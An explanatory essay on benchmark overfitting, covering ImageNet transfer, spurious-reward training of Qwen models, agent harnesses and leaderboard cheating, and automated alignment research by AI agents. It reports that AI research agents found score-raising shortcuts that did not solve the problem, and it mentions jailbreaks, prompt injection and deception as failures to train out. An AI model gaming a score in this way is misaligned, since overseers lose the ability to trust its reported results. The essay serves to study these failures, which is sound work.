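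*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new test sets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test set grew to about 1.7 points on the new one, and a one-point lead on ImageNet grew to 1.1.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Entrants can repeatedly check their models against a public test set, which gives them many chances to overfit. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025). In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed such studies and found little or no overfitting from test set reuse on more than 100 Kaggle classification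 competitions, and on MNIST and ImageNet. They caution that most of this evidence concerns classification, and that overfitting may be worse on benchmarks where the task is to predict a number.

Data overfitting still occurs when people tune on small amounts of data. Schneider and colleagues re-analysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning never produced a noticeable improvement. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the chosen settings were as good on test data as any earlier choice in the same run. In about 10%, they were worse than the settings the run started with. Results varied a lot between collections, and one showed almost no such losses.

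The fresh ImageNet and Kaggle data are new samples of a known problem, like new booking requests for the same airline's website, so they can't show whether a method is customised to that problem. They test what Liao and colleagues call *internal validity*, which is the soundness of a result on its own benchmark, rather than *external validity*, which is whether the result extends to other problems.

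### From ImageNet to other images

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested the external kind. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. They trained each model further on six other datasets, tuning the settings extensively for each. Experts had assembled these datasets for practical purposes, such as diagnosing plant disease, and not by collecting images from the web.

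Across all models, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results on the other datasets, but this relationship mostly vanished among the better models. The table covers models above 70% on ImageNet, and its last column gives the expected improvement on a 100-point scale when ImageNet accuracy rises by ten points.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Improvement per ten ImageNet points |
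|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

A flat line can also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. That probably explains the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet reached at least 98.5%. On the eye images, there was still room to improve. The winning competition entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. Fang and colleagues raised the scores of several models by using larger images, extra data and more *augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the images. With these changes, a 50-layer network scored 0.896, while a 152-layer network of the same type scored 0.890, even though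 the larger network does better on ImageNet.

In contrast, Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2019 that better ImageNet models did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that the makers of all 12 had collected their images from the web, often through the same image searches. They also reproduced the strong correlation for one of the 12, CIFAR-10, with their own procedure, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the contrasting results. ImageNet gains therefore seem to carry over well to other images from the web, even with different categories, and much less well to images from microscopes or clinics.

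The study covers only six datasets, and some of its conclusions depend on the measure. For skin cancer, the link with ImageNet is stronger when performance is measured by accuracy rather than by the competition's own metric. Fang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether researchers have over-optimised for ImageNet, since a gain can fail to transfer even when nobody has tuned too much. Changes other than network design don't always transfer either. One augmentation technique that raised ImageNet accuracy also helped on the two practical tasks where the team tried it, but another didn't. CLIP models, which learned from a larger and more varied collection of images, did better than all the earlier models when they took larger images as input.

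Another result supports testing on several problem families. For five of the six datasets, a model's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its score on that dataset, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy. The tasks therefore shared something that ImageNet did not measure, although they seem to have little in common.

### Training methods that worked on one family of language models

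When a method for training language models is tested, the starting model is part of the test problem, so a method could be customised to one family of models just as an agent can be customised to one website. Research on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* produced evidence of this in 2025. In this training, a model writes several answers to a question, such as a maths problem, and a program checks each one. The training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

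*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse substitutes. The starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which many teams used for this research. It originally scored 49.4% on MATH-500, the set of maths problems used to measure the results.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
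| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could easily have thought it worked.

The team then repeated the training on eight more models. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but spurious rewards almost never helped the six Llama and OLMo models. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

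Shao and colleagues also re-tested two published methods. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and one-shot reinforcement learning trains on a single example. On Qwen models, both methods matched training with correct rewards. On the other model families, the methods often produced no gain. Their 2025 paper lists several other methods whose evidence came mainly or entirely from Qwen models, which they did not re-test.

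Part of the explanation is that, even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often worked through problems by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain from random rewards. With 65% of answers in code, the model's accuracies with and without code give 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the starting score. If the model always used code and its accuracy with code stayed the same, it would reach 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, so either the answers with code also became more accurate or something else improved.

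Some gains may look large because the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Training that mainly teaches a model to put its answer where the checking program searches for it would produce such a gain, and so would a better prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reported that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%.

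Researchers also disagree about how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. In the revised paper of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a safeguard in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO compares the new probability of each piece of text with the old one and stops rewarding increases once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, as the formula in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows. If ε is 0.2, a piece of text with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. For one with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally often, but this asymmetry can shift the model towards what it already tends to do.

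The rival explanation is contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* blames it for unreliable results in this line of research, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers of the network where training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Some of its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is not strong evidence of a leak, because a model could also improve for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. That makes contaminated training questions a less likely cause, but the model could still have seen the test questions.

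On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. The 2025 problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On those, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Most of the gain from spurious rewards was therefore missing on problems the models can't have seen. This fits contamination, although the newer problems may simply be harder for the models.

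Whichever explanation is right, a large gain on Qwen models was poor evidence that a training method would work on others. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference recommends testing on several model families and including random rewards as a control. If random rewards do nearly as well as a new method, the method's own reward signal explains little of the gain. The paper's experiments used only mathematical benchmarks and models with at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show whether such gains carry over to other subjects or to much larger models. Researchers have since tried other kinds of re-test, including running agent harnesses (the code and prompts around a language model) on unseen games and checking methods that AI systems discovered.

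### Which gains carried over

Gains survived best on new samples of the same problem, where rankings hardly changed. They also survived on different problems that shared the feature the method relied on. For example, ImageNet improvements helped on other photographs from the web, and EPOpt helped on walking robots. Early progress on ImageNet carried over widely, and so did training with correct rewards, which improved models from several families.

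The gains that vanished depended on something missing from the new tests, such as a minimum at the centre or a habit of writing code. The case of exploration bonuses is less clear because the re-test also changed the learning algorithm. Later improvements in network design did little for medical images, though they held up well on new ImageNet photographs.

These studies don't show how much of a benchmark gain typically survives on other problems. The teams chose methods and benchmarks they had some reason to examine, and their measures of success can't be converted into a common percentage. A fair estimate would require re-testing a random sample of published methods on problems their designers had not used.

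## Are today's AI agents built for their benchmarks?

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent's *harness* as the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic around its language model. Designers can customise an agent to a benchmark without training a model by writing what they know about the test into any of these parts. Some agents have topped a leaderboard partly this way. Since late 2025, however, general harnesses have matched or beaten specialised ones on several benchmarks, though not on all.

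The flight-booking agent's built-in page addresses would be part of its harness, where a designer could just as easily store answers to the test requests. *AI Agents That Matter* considers overfitting a much more serious problem for agents than contaminated training data, because a designer can program knowledge of the test into an agent, while contamination only exposes a model to it during training. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so a simple table of answers could in principle score 100%.

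Something similar has since happened on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer terminal. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, a submitted agent called OB-1 had encrypted solutions in its program file, and its makers later apologised publicly. Another agent, Pilot, loaded the folder of tests for each task, which its makers said was an accident. The Terminal-Bench team removed both from the leaderboard. Under the benchmark's rules, giving an agent any task-specific information is cheating.

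### STeP and the fixed web addresses

Customisation is harder to judge when the harness contains procedures instead of answers. The best-known case is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024. The benchmark's six sites are copies of GitLab, Reddit, Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, a shop and a content management system. STeP completed 35.8% of the 812 tasks, more than twice as many as the best agent in WebArena's original paper and over ten percentage points more than the runner-up.

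*AI Agents That Matter* reports that STeP's designers wrote policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, several of the Reddit tasks involve visiting a user's profile, and STeP's policy is to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's current base address. An agent without the policy would have to find a link to the profile on the page. The shortcut works for every user on the copied site, so new tasks about other users would not reveal that the agent depends on it, but it would fail if the site changed the format of its addresses.

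These small risks add up because one task may require dozens of such steps. If each of 24 steps has a 2% chance of no longer working, the chance that all of them work is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. WebArena's copied sites don't change over time, so its scores don't reflect this risk. On entirely new websites, none of the hand-written policies would work.

STeP's designers wanted policies that can be combined to accomplish a fixed set of tasks known in advance, not an agent for the whole web. *AI Agents That Matter* agrees that their choices make sense for that purpose. Given that purpose, tailoring STeP to those tasks isn't overfitting, but its 35.8% score is a poor estimate of how it would do on other websites.

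The score does not show how much STeP gained from its policies. Measuring that would require running it without them. The score is also slightly unreliable because STeP's team left out eight tasks and marked some failures as successes, and because limits on how often an agent could post on the copied Reddit site made some tasks harder than intended.

### What agent benchmarks hold back

WebArena had no hidden tasks that could have exposed STeP's shortcuts, and few other agent benchmarks held back suitable material. The 2024 version of *AI Agents That Matter* audited 17 of them to check whether each held back the right kind of material for the generality it was meant to test. The audit was lenient, because it also counted a benchmark as adequate if its makers had only said they planned to add such material.

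| Intended generality | What the benchmark should hold back | Benchmarks that did, or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Ordinary samples | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed. Seven of the other 12 had no held-out test set and no announced plan to add one. The benchmarks with the broadest aims did worst, although a customised agent can mislead people most on those benchmarks.

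These figures describe the field in mid-2024. Some prominent benchmarks now withhold more of their tasks. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, has a second, undisclosed set of papers. SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark from the company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial codebases, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*.

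Hidden papers and codebases can expose an agent that contains answers or procedures for the public ones. But they test the same job under new conditions, so in the audit's terms they suit a task-specific benchmark and not a domain-general one. Terminal-Bench's team instead keeps revising its tasks. For version 4.0 it removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. This limits the effect of leaked answers, but developers can still study the current tasks.

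### Specialised harnesses against a general one

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) measured how much better a harness made for one benchmark performs than a general one. Some of them also wrote *AI Agents That Matter*. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

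For most benchmarks, the team used a harness that earlier researchers had made for that benchmark. The team also built a generalist harness and ran it on three benchmarks with the same prompts and general-purpose tools. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, the specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons in which both harnesses used the same model. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of real software issues to fix, the specialised harness was more accurate in 11 of 12. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

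A model's accuracy could differ greatly between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes the leaderboard's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the generalist one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively.

The third benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, simulates an airline's customer service. Its official code included an agent whose prompt contained examples of how to handle requests, and some of these examples were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they discarded the results. Anyone who built on the official agent would have copied the leaked tasks too, much as newcomers to GLUE inherited its tricks.

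Apart from that agent, it is unclear whether the specialised harnesses were overfitted. SWE-Agent, the harness for software issues, gives a model special commands for editing code, which should also help with software outside the benchmark. CORE-Agent, the harness for CORE-Bench, has prompts about reproducing papers, which would help a scientist trying to reproduce one. The team ran nearly all of these harnesses only on their own benchmarks, so it couldn't measure how much their specialisation hurts performance elsewhere.

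Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed a later version of the leaderboard's data, covering 18 models. They confirm that most specialised harnesses improved accuracy, and in some cases one matched the accuracy of the generalist harness at about a hundredth of the cost. They warn that these harnesses may be overfitted, but note that many are quite general in design. On ScienceAgentBench, a data-analysis benchmark, the specialised harness consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA, which combines web searches with reasoning, its specialised harness helped some models and hurt others.

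All these comparisons use a single general harness as the baseline, so they can't show that general harnesses as a group are worse. A better general harness might have closed the gap, and on CORE-Bench one soon did.

### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

In December 2025 the leaderboard's team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding harness, than in the specialised CORE-Agent, and the team confirmed this. The remaining scores in this table come from the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and all date from before the team corrected some grading errors.

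| Model | Generalist harness | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 42% | 78% |

After the corrections, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95%. If the team had used only the specialised harness, they would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than the older Opus 4.1.

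The team is unsure why Claude Code did so much better. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hinder stronger ones. The second explanation can't fully account for the gap, because Opus 4.5 did even worse in the generalist harness, which lacks those instructions. CORE-Agent and the generalist harness both use the smolagents software library, which may have limited the model's performance.

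If the first explanation is right, the harness and the model are customised to each other instead of to the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which outside developers can't easily copy. They consider this plausible but have no direct evidence that it explains the scores. A model trained this way could do well on many benchmarks in its own harness but perform worse in another.

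### Engineering and biology

Specialised agents are also common in engineering simulation, where a user might ask for the airflow around a car. These agents typically divide the work among a planner, a writer, a runner and a reviewer, and search a curated library about one simulation program. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) compared such agents with four general coding harnesses that lacked both features.

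The largest benchmark, FoamBench, has 110 cases for OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluids. An agent succeeds if its solution is close enough to a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code succeeded on 96.4% of the cases, compared with 88.2% for the specialised agent. On five smaller benchmarks, the best general harness equalled or beat the specialised agent. However, these benchmarks have only 8 to 21 tasks each, and on three of them both scored 100%.

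Shi and Zhang took the specialised agents' scores from the original papers and did not rerun those agents with the newer models. The eight-point lead on FoamBench may therefore be due to a better model, so it does not show that the specialised machinery would add nothing to Opus 4.6. Shi and Zhang's tests of individual components are more informative because they use the same model throughout.

| Setup on FoamBench, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Success |
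|---|---|
| No tutorials | 80.9% |
| Tutorials available if the agent wants them | 92.7% |
| Agent must read the relevant tutorial | 96.4% |
| Must-read tutorial, plus an instruction to reflect on its work | 96.4% |
| Must-read tutorial, but at most two runs of OpenFOAM's tools | 71.8% |

Instructing the agent to reflect made no difference. Letting it run the simulation, read the errors and try again helped a lot, but general coding harnesses already provide this. The tutorials were the only specialised input that helped. Without them, the general harness scored below the specialised agent's published result, so the headline result depends on specialised knowledge but not on a specialised harness.

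The more closely the tutorials resemble the test cases, the more they customise the agent to the benchmark. A tutorial that explains how to specify a boundary in OpenFOAM is useful for any OpenFOAM problem. But if a test case is a slightly altered tutorial, reading that tutorial is closer to reading the answer. Testing the agent on simulations unlike any in the tutorials would help show whether the tutorials give it general knowledge of OpenFOAM or near-copies of the answers.

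In biology, a specialised harness did better than Claude Code even with a fairly recent model. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests the analysis of spatial biology data, which record where in a tissue particular molecules occur. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.7% in a harness from Latch, 48.1% in Claude Code and 38.4% in a minimal harness. The gains held across data from different measuring platforms, which suggests that the Latch harness helps with this kind of analysis in general, not just with one source of data. But all the data come from the same benchmark, so this is weaker evidence than a test on data from elsewhere.

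### Do coding benchmarks use a common harness?

A benchmark's organisers can keep customised harnesses from affecting a comparison by running every model in the same harness. SWE-bench, which tests agents on resolving real issues in 12 Python projects, now compares models this way by default on SWE-bench Verified, its human-checked set of 500 tasks. For this comparison, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model types a command, reads the result and types another. The team fixes bugs and unclear prompts but does not tune the harness for higher scores.

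The full leaderboard still accepts any system, from simple loops to agents that make several attempts and review them. The SWE-bench team considers all of these valid ways to fix software issues, and introduced the common harness to compare language models. Users can view the common-harness results to compare models or the full leaderboard to compare complete agents.

Other evaluators do the same. Vals AI uses a minimal harness for SWE-bench because the benchmark tests the harness and model together, and AI companies report their results in different ways. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs all models in Terminus 2, which gives a model only a command line. The Terminal-Bench team built the first Terminus as a neutral test-bed and deliberately kept it simple.

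The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists several models both in a common harness, Terminus 2, and in their makers' own harnesses, so it shows how much the harness changes their scores. The Terminal-Bench team ran these tests itself in May and June 2026.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
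| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a stated margin of two to three points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The makers' harnesses do slightly better in most cases, but by much less than the 34 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini. These harnesses are also general coding tools, so even a real lead would not be evidence that they were customised for Terminal-Bench.

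*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026), a conference paper on the same benchmark, found a much larger effect in some conditions. Switching an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, and the paper concludes that the drop came mostly from the slower Terminus 2 running out of time. A common harness with a tight time limit can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

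*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used a different kind of test and also found little advantage for the companies' harnesses. It compared them with two general harnesses that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, normally uses. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

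Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but made no clear difference on METR's tasks. This fits the suspicion that something in the CORE-Bench harnesses was lowering the model's score. METR adds that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while its tasks run without human help, so the test may not measure some of what those harnesses do well.

Even with a neutral harness, the model itself can be customised to a benchmark. Training on similar issues from the same 12 Python projects would raise a model's SWE-bench score in any harness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

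The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is moving away from a single harness. Its team had assumed that models and harnesses could be combined freely, but *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says this may no longer hold. The team is considering, among other changes, finding harnesses that suit particular models. That would give a better estimate of what each model can do, but it would again make it unclear how much of a score is due to the harness.

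### Do stronger models need custom harnesses less?

Early harnesses did many things that models could not do reliably, such as planning, keeping track of files and recovering from errors. If models now do these things themselves, a specialised harness should add less. Results on three benchmarks fit this explanation. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with about 100 lines of code, according to SWE-bench. On CORE-Bench, the specialised harness helped Opus 4.1 but not the newer Opus 4.5. On FoamBench, an instruction to reflect added nothing to what Opus 4.6 already did.

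None of these cases isolates the effect of model strength. The newer Claude models may be better adapted to Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than Opus 4.1, also did better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The clearest test would be to run models of increasing strength in the same two harnesses, one general and one specialised, and check whether the performance gap between the harnesses shrinks.

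*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) partly tests whether agents depend on set-ups made for one domain. It moved ten models from such set-ups to a general one. Most lost between 10% and 30% of their score on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a leading model at the time, lost more than 60% on reasoning tasks. A model's general strength was therefore not enough to predict how much it would lose.

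In the most recent study, published in October 2026, Rodionov found that custom procedures still help. Rodionov ran a general agent based on Codex, without changing its code or prompts, on Terminal-Bench, a set of mazes and ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. On the games, it did worse than an agent with a harness made for ARC-AGI-3. The gap remained with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) classes such tailoring to the benchmark as domain-specific overfitting.

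The specialised harness told the agent how to organise its notes by level and attempt, and it handled restarts after a lost game. It contained no extra rules or solutions. The general agent's description of the game also explained how to restart, but the model did not use this information reliably. When Rodionov had a script, rather than the model, carry out the restarts, the general agent made up roughly 34% to 60% of the gap.

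This complicates the lesson from FoamBench, where knowledge helped and procedures did not. In one part of Rodionov's study, giving GPT-5.5 more knowledge, by having it play seven tutorial mazes before the real one, lowered its scores. The tutorials helped the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at one setting for how long it reasons, but had mixed effects at a higher one.

The June 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* recommends building a general harness with separate add-ons for each domain, and testing whether improvements carry over to other tasks and models. Rodionov's study includes such a test. One changed instruction encouraged the general agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a script then reminded it of the goal and let it continue. This raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings, and helped in seven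 of eight comparisons on the mazes. On Terminal-Bench, the effects were small, with some scores rising and others falling. The instruction contains nothing about any of the three benchmarks, so its gains are unlikely to come from customisation. However, they required more computation, and Rodionov could not tell how much of the improvement came from that alone.

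## What happens when AI systems search for methods against a benchmark?

A research AI system can build and score far more variants of a method than a person can, and it often has little besides the score to judge them by. Both make customised methods more likely. In the earlier numerical example, going from 100 to 10,000 variants on one problem family added 3.0 points to the winner's score but only 0.6 to the part that carries over. A person tuning by hand may also drop a variant because it looks like a trick that works on one dataset. An agent told to maximise a number has no reason to do that unless its instructions include one.

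*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which had agents develop software for Quran recitations, points out that its raw score could not show whether an agent had found a better algorithm or memorised the evaluation set. Held-out examples can show this, but only a test on other problems can show how general the better algorithm is. Anthropic ran such tests in two 2026 studies of *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The methods from the April study transferred only partly to other problems, and those from the August study transferred better.

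### Weak teachers and strong students

In the April study, the agents worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task with no better supervision than those labels. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

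PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and "strong ceiling" is its performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

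The 2023 paper often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks when the student was large, but usually only about a tenth in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a preference task of this kind, with a half-billion-parameter teacher and a four-billion-parameter student. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and the agents shared findings and code. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server that held the correct answers returned a PGR for each submission.

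Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% of questions right. The agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and the team disqualified those entries.

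The 0.97 somewhat overstates how well the methods work, even on this dataset. The agents could submit as often as they liked and chose methods by their test scores, so Wen and colleagues say the test set was essentially a validation set. Some test questions came from different sources than the training data, but the agents received scores on those too.

### How far the April methods carried over

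The team then applied two of the agents' methods to new data, where the task was to judge whether a solution to a maths or programming problem was correct. They could retune each method's settings but not add or remove components. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the 0.47 was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

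Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's own predictions before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths. Similarly, in the re-tests of older methods, a gain survived where the new problem shared the feature the method depended on.

They also found that testing ideas on harder or differently sourced questions within a subject was not enough to show that the ideas were general. On maths and code, ideas that exploited patterns in a dataset still did well on the team's out-of-distribution questions. The team therefore recommends letting agents search on several datasets and domains, then testing their ideas on entirely new ones.

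A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore did not directly test the method that scored 0.97.

The method the team tried estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one reply to the other. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they only asked the model for a one-token choice between A and B. I would not conclude much from one failed trial, especially when the measurement could plausibly explain it. But the failure fits their broader conclusion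 that the agents' ideas "tend to exploit structures specific to the dataset and models" on which the agents found them.

### Ten failures, with several benchmarks for each

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner put much of that advice into practice. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

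The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once, some of which were separate parts of a single published benchmark. For each one, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on each of two others has an ordinary average of 30%, but a geometric mean of only 12.6%. If it fails to improve one of the benchmarks at all, its overall score is zero.

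The agents never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and did so only after a monitoring model had checked their code for benchmark data and other banned material.

For all ten failures, the method with the best overall score also improved results on a held-out benchmark hidden from the agents. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose whichever leading method did best on the held-out benchmark and ran two more tests on it. The first used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. In the second test, the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

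The held-out benchmarks differed in how closely they resembled the ones the agents had optimised against. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, the agents optimised against text tasks and the held-out benchmark tested an agent that uses tools, which is close to a hidden problem family. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used more games from a collection the agents had already optimised against, which is closer to new levels of a familiar game. The Petri results are stronger evidence, because the auditor's scenarios share no format with any of the benchmarks and the team did not use Petri scores to choose these methods.

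The training may also have weakened general abilities. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged them, but the check was too coarse to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20%. The comparison mostly measures the value of trying many variants, because the agents' figure for each failure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The best human proposal on deception also came much closer to the agents' results than the average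 one did.

### One benchmark against several

Chen and colleagues tested whether the methods were general because they had been optimised against several benchmarks. They ran new teams of agents that received a score from only one benchmark, then evaluated the resulting methods on other benchmarks for the same failure.

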